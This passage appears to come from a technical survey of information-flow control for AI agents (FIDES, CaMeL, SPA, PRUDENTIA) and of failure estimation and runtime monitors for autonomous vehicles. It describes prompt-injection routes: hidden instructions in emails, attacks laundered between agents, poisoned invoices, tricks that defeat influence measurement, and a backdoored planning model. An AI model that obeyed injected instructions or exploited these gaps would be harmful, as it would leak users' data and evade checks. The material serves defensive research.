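Most IFC systems build on *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Dorothy Denning, 1976). *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies Denning's model to agents by attaching two kinds of label to data. A *confidentiality* label records who may read the data, and an *integrity* label records whether the data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) traces the rules for these labels to two classic security models. Under Bell–LaPadula, sensitive data must not reach anyone who is not authorized to read it. Under Biba, untrusted data must not influence an action that requires trusted input.

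A *lattice* is a set of labels ordered from less to more restricted, in which any two labels have a *join*, written ⊔. The join is the least restricted label that is at least as restricted as both. If software makes z from x and y, then z gets the label

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y).

For integrity, T ⊔ U = U, because one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, each label can be a list of permitted readers, and the join keeps only the readers on both lists.

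Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to compare the company's payroll file with a table of pension rates. Dan, an outside adviser, emailed the table to her and to Priya in finance. The company trusts the payroll file, which Ruth, Priya and Ruth's manager Omar may read. It does not trust Dan's attachment, which Ruth, Priya and Dan may read. The software puts both into one model call, so the output's label is

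(T, {Ruth, Priya, Omar}) ⊔ (U, {Ruth, Priya, Dan}) = (U, {Ruth, Priya}).

The software can apply two checks before the assistant emails this output to anyone. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls them *permitted flow* and *trusted action*. Permitted flow requires every recipient to be on the output's list of readers. Trusted action requires that nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send. If the model decided to send the email after reading Dan's table, the trusted action check fails for every recipient, because the table could have contained an instruction.

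| Recipient | May read | If passing either check is enough | If the email must pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Both files | Allowed | Blocked |
| Omar | Only the payroll file | Blocked | Blocked |
| Dan | Only the attachment | Blocked | Blocked |
| The rival | Neither file | Blocked | Blocked |

Kolluri and colleagues accept either check for tools that send data out. Under that rule, an injected instruction could make the assistant send Priya a pointless email, but the email would reveal nothing she was not allowed to read. The block on Omar looks excessive, since Dan would hardly mind if Ruth's manager learned the pension rates. It happens because the software took the list of readers from the addresses on Dan's email, as Costa and colleagues did in their tests. A company could avoid the block by letting all its staff read incoming business mail.

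### Why labels accumulate

In an ordinary program, each line shows which values it uses. A payslip program may print the date next to the salary, but anyone who reads the code can see that the date does not depend on the salary. A language model calculates every token from the whole prompt, and nobody can tell from the answer which parts of the prompt affected it, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. If Ruth asks when the next payday is while both files are in the prompt, the answer "Friday" gets the label (U, {Ruth, Priya}) too.

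Agents make this worse because each tool result stays in the conversation. After n results, the label of the conversation is

ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ,

which can become more restricted but never less. If the assistant reads emails to Ruth from two different outsiders, only Ruth may read what it writes next. A single untrusted email also makes the conversation untrusted for the rest of the task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this *label explosion*. It defeats the purpose of labelling, because the labels no longer distinguish a payday from a salary.

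### CaMeL

The labels would accumulate more slowly if the model that chooses the actions never read untrusted text. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models for this reason. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and others published in 2025, adds labels and a program that connects the two models.

Suppose Ruth types, "Find the new pension rate in Dan's email and send it to Priya." *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes an extension of CaMeL, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explain what happens next.

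1. **Planning.** The first model receives only Ruth's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this:

```
email = find_email(sender="Dan", topic="pension rate")
rate = ask_reader("What is the new rate?", email)
send_email(to="Priya", body=rate)
```

2. **Running.** An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores Dan's email in a variable and tags it with its source and permitted readers. The first model never receives the email.
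3. **Reading.** The second line passes the email to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter gives this value the email's tags.
4. **Checking.** Before the last line runs, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their tags to the policy for that tool. The policy is a Python function that returns "allow" or "deny".

If Dan's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the payroll file, the second model may well obey it, but it can only return the wrong text as the rate. The program has no line that opens the payroll file, and the email cannot add one. A request to send the rate "to the address in Dan's email" would be riskier, because whoever wrote the email would choose the recipient. A policy can prevent this by requiring the address to come from a trusted source.

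The first model writes its program without seeing any data, so it needs the format of each tool's results in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these formats to the tool descriptions before CaMeL agents could do their tasks reasonably well. The program can contain an "if" statement, which lets the content of an email determine which of several prepared steps comes next. But CaMeL cannot carry out a request such as "do whatever Dan asks", because the first model would have to write steps for every possible email.

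### FIDES

FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built, is more flexible. Its model plans one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent, while the software keeps a label for the conversation so far. If a tool result would make that label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. It shows the model everything else. For example, the model might see the date of Dan's email but only a variable's name in place of the body.

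The model can pass the variable to a tool without opening it, or have a second, isolated model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, which CaMeL's first model cannot do. If it does, the conversation takes on the variable's label, and the checks may block later tool calls.

Limiting the form of an answer can avoid that penalty. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to check her latest emails and create a calendar event if anyone has requested a meeting. The second model reads the emails and may answer only "yes" or "no". FIDES includes the type of answer in the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted "yes" where it would reject untrusted text. After a "yes", the second model extracts the details into another variable, which the first model passes to the calendar tool without reading. An attacker could still put a false meeting in Ruth's calendar, but a single "yes" is too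 short to carry an instruction to send email. Such a policy also needs to limit the number of questions, since k yes-or-no answers can carry k bits.

CaMeL can express its policies as a separate function for each tool, with detailed conditions such as requiring an address to come from the company directory, whereas FIDES applies a few general rules for comparing labels. Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantee depends on every one of these functions being correct and complete.

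*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the separation further by letting the model that reads untrusted text keep its tools. The labels determine which calls it may still make.

### Declassification and endorsement

Strict labels forbid much ordinary work. For example, a company could not publish its total wage bill, because the total depends on confidential salaries. *Declassification* is a controlled exception that releases specified confidential information. *Endorsement* is the corresponding exception for integrity, and lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose.

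An exception is dangerous if an attacker can trigger it. *Robust declassification* therefore requires that the decision to release information come from a trusted context. If Ruth types "Send the total wage bill to the board" and the model has read nothing untrusted, the email only has to pass the trusted-action check. Once the model has opened Dan's email, the same call needs a person's approval.

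Endorsement can reduce the number of approvals. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. The user can approve ten separate calls, or endorse the email once and let the agent carry out the whole list. But endorsing the email also endorses any instruction hidden in it, whereas separate approval prompts would give the user a chance to notice an action that was not on the list.

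Their own agent offers endorsement but not declassification. Whether releasing private information is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so they prefer to ask about each call. For example, approving one email that contains the total wage bill is much safer than removing the confidentiality label from the payroll file.

A signature could help justify an exception, for example if a known company had signed the documentation for its calendar tool, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns against trusting signed text automatically.

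### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with labels and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
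| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Label accumulation explains the large losses in the middle column. FIDES recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where the policy let many tools run in an untrusted conversation, so hiding the data only made the tasks harder. GPT-4o also used the variables poorly. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

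The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without checks and none against any agent with them. When FIDES hid data but did not check calls, 21 attacks succeeded, because nothing stopped the model from opening a variable and then following instructions in it. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted a few successes even with the checks on, but the researchers inspected these and judged that none were real injections.

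The zero is partly due to how they assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has to label the fields in its mailbox before it knows which ones attackers will use, and an attack through a field it wrongly trusts could pass every check.

Kolluri and colleagues improved on these results with PRUDENTIA, which they built on FIDES. PRUDENTIA gives the model the labels and the rules that apply to each tool. The model has to explain its plan before it opens a variable, and it can ask the user to endorse the contents. The next table shows the results with GPT-5.

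| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to IFC because they counted a task as failed if a protected agent needed approval, but let the unprotected agent act without it. Many real products ask the user before every consequential action. PRUDENTIA completed twice as many tasks on its own as an agent of that kind. This is a good argument for products where users must approve each action, but it does not apply to products that run without approvals.

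PRUDENTIA's advantage depends on the model. With GPT-4o, it completed only 42.5% of tasks without user approval, compared with 50.3% for FIDES. Depending on the type of task, it also cost an average of 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task with GPT-4o, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES and 0.4 to 1.1 cents for an ordinary agent with labels. Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce the cost. They assumed that users approve every legitimate call and stop every malicious one, which tired users will not always do.

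PRUDENTIA stopped every attack on WASP, another benchmark, without asking for approval, whereas attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the website and the model. But WASP has only two legitimate tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and the agent can do both without reading anything a stranger wrote.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives an early figure of 67% for CaMeL's task completion on AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues later tested CaMeL with newer models on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates work to four others. It reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models seem to be better at writing programs for data they have not seen, but the loss is still considerable.

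### Labels across several agents and several days

Labels protect a system only if they stay with the data when it moves to another component. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how a group of CaMeL agents can lose them. A user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. The coordinator got the applications from a database agent. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database, but neither agent showed it to its planning model. The coordinator then put the summary, which included the instruction, into a message to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

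Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. The researchers call the failure *boundary laundering* because untrusted data became trusted when it passed from one agent to another. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each message one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels.

They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. With GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time without CaMeL, 0.5% with ordinary CaMeL in each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The new channel lowered the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench by an average of 3.2 percentage points. None of the 949 attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the benchmark cannot measure how much protection CaMeL adds for that model. The researchers caution that stronger, adaptive attacks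 might succeed. They also ran CaMeL without any data policies, so the results cover only attacks that change what an agent does, not those that put a false value into a legitimate action.

Saved data can lose its labels in a similar way. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that retrieves an invoice on Monday and is asked on Tuesday to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If an attacker put his own account number in the invoice, the attack may succeed a day after the agent read the invoice. Their system, SPA, stores the invoice with its label. On Tuesday the planning model receives only a description of the stored item, and SPA retrieves the invoice's contents with their original label when the plan runs.

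SPA also checks the labels throughout the plan before it calls any tool. If the plan breaks a rule, SPA rejects it and does not let the model try again, since a model that kept revising an unsafe plan might eventually find a version that passed. Attacks never succeeded on AgentDojo and succeeded 0.2% of the time on a version with several requests in a row. But the checks reduced task completion by a little under half. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 53.0% of tasks without the checks and 29.0% with them. On the version with several requests, the figures were 62.5% and 35.3%.

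Most of this loss came from the integrity rule. An agent that pays an invoice has to use an account number that an outsider wrote, and the label is the same whether the number is right or wrong. The company therefore needs some other check before it endorses the number, such as a comparison with its own record of the supplier's account.

### What the guarantee covers

These systems guarantee that software will block any call that breaks the rules on labels, however skilled the attacker who wrote the injected text is. The guarantee depends on correct initial labels, a correct policy, and an interpreter that tracks every value and checks every call.

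CaMeL and FIDES also assume that the planning model, the user and the tools are trustworthy. Suppose someone at the vendor had trained the planning model to send drafts about Halden to the rival. The trusted-action check would allow the email, because nothing untrusted in the conversation caused it. The permitted-flow check would still block it, which is a reason to require both checks for confidential files. The planning model also reads tool descriptions, so a malicious description could mislead it. SPA has an optional mode that hides the descriptions and lets the model plan with imaginary tools, but this often fails because the software cannot match the imaginary tools to real ones.

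For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove a property called *explicit secrecy*. Let d₁ and d₂ be two sets of stored data that differ only in their secrets, and write d₁ ≈ d₂ if an outsider could not tell them apart. Let g be the effect of one fixed sequence of steps. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

The property treats the sequence of steps as fixed, so it does not cover what an outsider can learn from which steps were taken. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to order a leaving card from a shop for every employee who has left the payroll this month. The orders contain no confidential text, but the shop can count them to learn how many employees left. A stronger property, *noninterference*, would also rule out this leak. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for agents, because an agent that had read anything secret could then make almost no calls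 that an outsider might observe.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs that one plan with two models and CaMeL-style labels is secure whatever the second model does, while a similar plan, in which the data determines the next step, leaks information despite having the same labels and monitor. Tallam and Miller point out that an outsider could also learn something from how long a program takes or whether it stops with an error.

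An attacker cannot easily create such leaks in CaMeL, because the first model writes the program from Ruth's request alone. He has to wait for a request that happens to produce a program that leaks. The interpreter can also label each step with whatever determined that it would run, as SPA does, but this blocks more legitimate calls.

The labels also do not make untrusted content true. Costa and colleagues note that an email could cause the second model to return an empty summary without breaking any rule. Tallam and Miller describe a document whose hidden instruction to forward a file ends up in the summary the user reads. If Ruth believes the summary and asks the assistant to forward the file, the software will treat the request as trusted because it comes from her. A company could reduce this risk by displaying the label next to the summary.

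The agent can also make bad decisions without any attack. In one AgentDojo task, a user asked the agent to change their password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The model decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without opening the variable that contained the payment's description, which was the most useful evidence. The policy allowed this because the amounts were trusted data.

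### How much data should share a label

If a whole email has one label, the software must hide the sender and date along with the body. FIDES labels each field separately, so it can trust the date that the mail server added while distrusting the body. In principle, it could also trust a sender's address that the server had verified. In another AgentDojo task, the agent had to find a password-reset link and sometimes failed because the labels did not distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones.

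Labelling smaller units of data helps only if the software separates them before they reach a model. The payroll file could have one label for names and departments, which all staff may read, and another for salaries. If ordinary code passes the model only the department column, the model can count the people in sales and all staff may still read the answer. If the whole file enters the prompt, the answer gets the label for salaries, even though the count required only one column.

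Labelling every token separately would therefore achieve little, since the model combines them all. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests using existing boundaries, such as those between messages or between text from different websites, although a single page can contain text from several people.

### Measuring influence instead of assuming it

Labels would accumulate less if software could tell which inputs had affected an answer. Costa and colleagues describe a method that Siddiqui and others published in 2024. It finds a subset of the messages that leads to a similar answer, then has the model answer again using only that subset. If Ruth asks about payday, the software might drop the pension table and keep the company calendar. The new answer cannot repeat anything from the table, so it does not need the table's label. The choice of messages could still reveal a little about the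 ones left out.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring how much information an answer contains about each input. A yes-or-no answer about a salary reveals at most one bit, so a company might give a few such answers to people without access to the payroll. The limit would have to be low, because 17 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify any whole-pound salary below £131,072 (2¹⁷).

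The paper also proposes measuring cause and effect. The software would remove or alter one input, run the model again and compare the probabilities of its actions:

influence of input j = distance between P(action | all inputs) and P(action | all inputs except j).

An attacker could defeat a simple version of this test by sending the same instruction in two emails. Removing either email would leave the other, so the action would remain about as likely and both emails would appear harmless. Testing every combination of inputs would reveal the trick, but 20 inputs have more than a million combinations. The third proposal is to examine the model's internal calculations and build a simpler description of them that software could use to track labels. The description would have to be accurate even for inputs designed by an attacker.

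*Sightline* (2026) measured how many unnecessary labels such methods can remove on AgentDojo. For an agent that used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, its method removed 50.0% of the labels from inputs with no influence, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. Almost all the calls that carried out an attack kept the label of the text that caused them, and an integrity policy blocked every one. These results are promising, but measured labels can miss an input that did have influence, an error that cautious labels avoid. A company might accept a few misses on emails to colleagues so that Ruth doesn't have to approve harmless ones. For emails to outsiders, it could still assume that any answer depends on the payroll file if the file was in the prompt.

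## Estimating system failure from model errors

A detector that misses 2% of obstacles may cause many accidents or almost none, depending on when the misses happen and how the rest of the system responds. Most research on this question concerns cars and aircraft, whose movements engineers can calculate.

Suppose a car's detector misses an obstacle in 2% of video frames, and the car fails to brake only after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability for a given run of five frames is

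0.02⁵ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁹,

or about 3 in a billion. But fog or an awkward viewing angle usually lasts longer than one frame. If another miss follows each miss with probability 0.9, the figure is 0.02 × 0.9⁴, or about 1.3%, which is four million times as high. The detector's error rate is 2% in both cases, so a test that reports only this rate cannot distinguish them.

An attacker can look for conditions in which the detector's misses cluster. Even an object that fools the detector in only some frames, like those Evtimov and colleagues described, may be enough to make the system fail. If an object caused a miss in 80% of frames, independently in each, the detector would miss all five frames in a given run of five 33% of the time.

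Real driving software has similar thresholds. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from the car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average.

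A raw error rate can also exaggerate the danger. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) calculated how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each missed object, and how much speed it would lose because of each false detection. On two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds the researchers chose for a critical error. They caution that such scores cannot replace tests of the whole vehicle.

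The software that decides how to drive, called the driving policy, matters as well. For each hazard,

P(accident) = P(detected) × P(policy fails | detected) + P(missed) × P(policy fails | missed).

If the detector misses one hazard in 1,000, and the policy fails on 0.1% of detected hazards and 10% of missed ones, the system fails on about 0.11% of all hazards. Halving the policy's failures on detected hazards would lower that rate by about 45%, compared with less than 5% for halving the detector's misses. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) also found that the policy's failure rate had the dominant effect, although this result depends on the paper's assumed values.

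### Replacing a vision model with a table of its errors

Ideally, engineers would prove what a neural network outputs for every image it could receive. But according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the methods for doing this only work on networks orders of magnitude smaller than current vision models. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues avoided this problem by analyzing the system with a table of probabilities in place of the camera and the network.

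Researchers studied an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. From each picture, its network, TaxiNet, estimates how far the plane is from the line and which way it points. To be safe, the plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

The researchers divided the positions into five zones and the headings into three. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled pictures and counted how often it confused one zone or heading with another. The result is a *confusion matrix*. For headings, it gives these probabilities:

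| True heading | Pictures | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They combined these probabilities with simple models of the controller and the plane's movement to produce a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A program called a model checker then calculated the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps. For 30 steps, this took less than a tenth of a second. The network's size doesn't affect the calculation, which uses only the table.

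One route to failure illustrates how the errors combine. The plane starts on the line and points straight ahead. TaxiNet reads the position correctly (84.2%) but reads the heading as left (30.4%), so the controller turns right. The plane is now to the right of the line and points right. If TaxiNet reads this position as central (33.9%) and the heading as left (10.7%), the controller turns right again and the plane exceeds the 35-degree limit. The probability of this sequence is

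0.842 × 0.304 × 0.339 × 0.107 ≈ 0.009,

or 0.9%. The first mistake is common, but the controller usually avoids making it worse because the second pair of misreadings has a probability of only 3.6%.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the second set of readings is independent of the first, given the plane's true position and heading. If the same glare caused all the mistakes, the probability could be as high as 26%, the chance of the first wrong turn alone.

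Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that rejects a picture if activity inside the network matches patterns associated with large errors. The system then takes another picture, and stops the plane after a set number of rejections in a row. The guard accepted 82.1% of the pictures. TaxiNet's accuracy on these was 76% for heading and 66% for position, compared with 70% and 62% on all the pictures. The calculated probability of failure was lower with the guard.

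The results are reliable only if the pictures are independent samples from the conditions the plane will meet, and those conditions never change. The researchers calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of pictures, but this was so slow that they could not get past four steps in two hours.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found that TaxiNet read the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright pictures but only 53.87% of dark ones. They built a separate table for each lighting condition and calculated the risk of straying too far from the line over 40 steps. The table below gives the worst case for a plane that is at least 90% likely to start on the line and pointing straight.

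| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One table for all pictures | 30.7% |

Using a single table assumes that the lighting changes at random at every step, which removes the correlation between errors made in the dark. This assumption overstates the risk in bright light about tenfold and understates the risk in the dark by nearly half. All these figures come from a coarse model of the plane and its controller, so they are not estimates for a real aircraft.

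Engineers may not know in advance how the lighting will change. Watson and colleagues therefore give a bound that holds for any order of conditions. If the risk in each stretch is at most ε, the risk over k stretches is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For ten stretches with a risk of 1% each, the bound is 9.6%. It holds only if each stretch leaves the plane in a state where the limit ε still applies to the next stretch.

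A new airport may have conditions that none of the tables cover. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, replace each probability with a range and calculate β, the highest probability of failure that the ranges allow. They then use data from the new environment to estimate the probability that its true error rates lie within the ranges. If that probability is 1 − γ, an operator can have the same confidence that the probability of failure is at most β. The method reliably detected changed environments in two simulated tasks, including driving a small car up a hill, but an airport would be much harder to model.

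### Searching for errors that cause a crash

*Falsification* looks for a specific situation in which a system violates a requirement, without estimating how often this happens. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) applies it to a simulated emergency braking system in a car approaching a stationary vehicle. The system uses radar to measure distances up to 30 metres and relies on an image classifier to detect the vehicle beyond that. The researchers could not test every image, because there are 256^1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 × 600 pixels.

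They simulated the car at starting speeds up to 40 miles per hour and distances up to 60 metres, first with an imaginary classifier that was always right and then with one that was always wrong. The starting conditions that were safe with the first classifier but led to a crash with the second formed the *region of uncertainty*, where the classifier's answer can determine whether the car crashes.

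The researchers could now concentrate on this region in their search for pictures that the classifier got wrong. They generated road scenes that varied in brightness and in the other vehicle's distance and sideways position. Finally, they ran the whole braking system with the misclassified scenes.

AlexNet, an early image classifier, failed to recognise a vehicle in the middle of the road in some dark pictures. Starting at 25 miles per hour, the car relying on it crashed from 40 metres away but not from 45 metres, although AlexNet was wrong in both cases. Another crash no longer happened when the researchers moved the vehicle to one side, where AlexNet recognised it. A second classifier, Inception-v3, missed a vehicle less than 5 metres away, but this made no difference because the system relied on radar at that distance.

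In another simulator, the researchers trained a network to detect cows on the road. It classified 95% of the held-out pictures correctly. Their search found pictures that the network misclassified, and most of the simulations they ran with these pictures ended with the car hitting the cow.

Finding a crash proves that the system can fail, but the system may be unsafe even if the search finds none. This search varied only a few features of the scene, so it could not have found a crash that happened only in rain. The search is still a better guide to attacks than an average error rate, because an attacker can run the same search and needs to find only one crash. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies language models to this kind of search.

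Engineers can also give the driving software a false list of objects instead of images. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces this technique through earlier work. The technique shows how the vehicle responds to an error, but not whether its detector would ever make that error.

### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can add a backup to limit the damage from errors they have not found. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes *run-time assurance*, in which a monitor watches the state of the system and intervenes when necessary. In the *Simplex* design, a complex controller normally drives the car. When the monitor detects danger, it switches to a simple controller whose behaviour engineers have verified. Other designs gradually adjust the complex controller's commands.

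Suppose the backup controller can only brake. A car travelling at v = 20 metres per second that slows by a = 8 metres per second every second needs

v² / 2a = 400 / 16 = 25 metres

to stop. If the brakes take half a second to respond, it travels another 10 metres first. The monitor must therefore switch before the gap falls below 35 metres. The proof of safety covers the monitor, the backup and the car's movement, so the complex controller can be a neural network that nobody has verified.

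The backup can guarantee safety only from certain states, which *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls the "high assurance region". If the monitor switches to the backup at 20 metres, even perfect braking will not prevent the crash, but switching at 100 metres will keep making the car brake unnecessarily. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) says that existing designs are too cautious and can in principle still allow accidents. In tests with aircraft models, its method used the experimental controller more often than existing designs while still guaranteeing safety.

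These guarantees also require the monitor to have the true distance. If it gets the distance from the same camera that gave the main controller wrong information, it will probably miss the obstacle too. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) describes failures like this, where every component keeps running but the system's estimate of its surroundings is wrong.

As with stacked filters, the important figure is how often the monitor fails when the main controller has failed. Suppose the controller creates a dangerous situation on one trip in 1,000. A monitor with its own radar that misses 1% of these situations allows one crash per 100,000 trips, while a monitor that shares the controller's camera and misses 60% of them allows 60 crashes over the same number of trips.

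In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tried to make a car safer without adding a sensor. They trained a second network to estimate which true states could have produced each reading from the vision system. The controller then acts on the riskiest of these states. For example, if the vision system reads a gap of 30 metres but the true gap could be anywhere from 22 to 34, the car behaves as though it is 22.

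The researchers tested this correction in 45 simulated scenarios that were unsafe with the original system. It prevented the safety violation in 33 and made the corrected trips only 2.8% longer on average. The researchers attribute the 12 failures to the second network, whose range of possible states did not always include the true state. The correction therefore makes the car less dependent on one learned component but adds dependence on another.

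In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex design for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models, including language models. The model may help interpret a scene or suggest a plan, but it does not control the machine directly. They also want vision components to report "unknown" in conditions they were not designed for, as a signal for the Simplex monitor to intervene.

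### What a test without failures can show

Testing the whole system includes all these interactions, but very rare failures require a very large number of tests. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

This is where the earlier bound of 2.3% for Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios came from. To support a claim that a system fails less than once in a million trials, testers need about three million trials without a failure. If they retrain the model, they have to start counting again.

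Correlated errors make the bound misleading. Three million video frames might come from only 1,000 drives, each with much the same weather and road throughout. If the frames within each drive nearly always succeed or fail together, the testers have closer to 1,000 independent trials, and the bound is 3 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million.

Testing the controller and monitor separately can reduce the number of trials. If 3,000 trips produce no dangerous situations, the probability of one occurring on a trip is below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If the monitor catches all 3,000 dangerous situations in a separate test, the same bound applies to its probability of missing one. Multiplying the bounds puts the probability of a missed dangerous situation on a trip below about one in a million after 6,000 trials, although the combined confidence may be as low as 90%. However, it is difficult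 to get 3,000 dangerous situations that are typical of those the controller would cause. Falsification can find examples, but it selects them for being difficult, so they are not a random sample.

None of these bounds applies to inputs that an attacker chooses. If one input in ten million causes a failure, three million random trials have a 74% chance of finding no failure, but an attacker needs to find only one such input.

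### Applying these methods to language-model agents

A confusion matrix needs a manageable list of states, each with a correct reading. The taxiing model had only 15 combinations of position and heading. But the state of Ruth's office assistant includes her mailbox, the assistant's saved notes and every sentence in the prompt. Changing one word could lead to a different action.

A rough version can still work for accidents in a narrow task. For the confusion between two people called Tom,

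P(leak) = P(two contacts share the name) × P(wrong one chosen | shared name) × P(checks fail | wrong one chosen).

If these probabilities were 5%, 2% and 10%, one request in 10,000 would cause a leak. Ruth's employer could estimate all three from ordinary requests. But these estimates would not help much against the rival, who can keep changing his email until he finds wording that works.

If each step of a 50-step task succeeded independently 99% of the time, the whole task would succeed only 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). But an agent's errors are likely to be correlated, because an error such as a wrong address remains in the conversation for later steps. The real success rate could be lower if one early mistake causes several others, or higher if the agent notices and corrects its mistakes.

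The two imaginary classifiers in Dreossi and colleagues' method are easier to adapt. Testers can replace the language model with a script that makes whatever tool calls an attacker would want, much as the CELLMATE team did with its 12 scripts. If the rest of the system blocks every harmful call, the model's error rate does not matter for that kind of harm. If some calls get through, testers can focus on those when they test the real model. They still need a realistic environment for those tests, and simulating how Ruth's colleagues would respond to an email is much harder than simulating a braking car.

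Run-time assurance carries over only partly to agents. A reference monitor can block an agent's tool call, but blocking is not always safe. If an agent moves a meeting and then loses permission to send email, it can't tell the attendees the new time. The monitor also needs a measurable sign of danger, such as the 35-metre gap, and a misleading contract summary has no such sign. The method suits actions that software can delay or reverse. For example, a bank could hold an agent's unusual payments until a person has checked them, and the hold would work whatever led the agent to request them.

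## Building and maintaining an assurance case

Before Ruth's employer switches the assistant on, someone has to decide whether these controls and tests provide enough protection. An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure in a stated use. It sets out the reasons for the decision so that others can check them. Engineers who deal mainly with accidents call it a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the safety case's formal introduction to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry.

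### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

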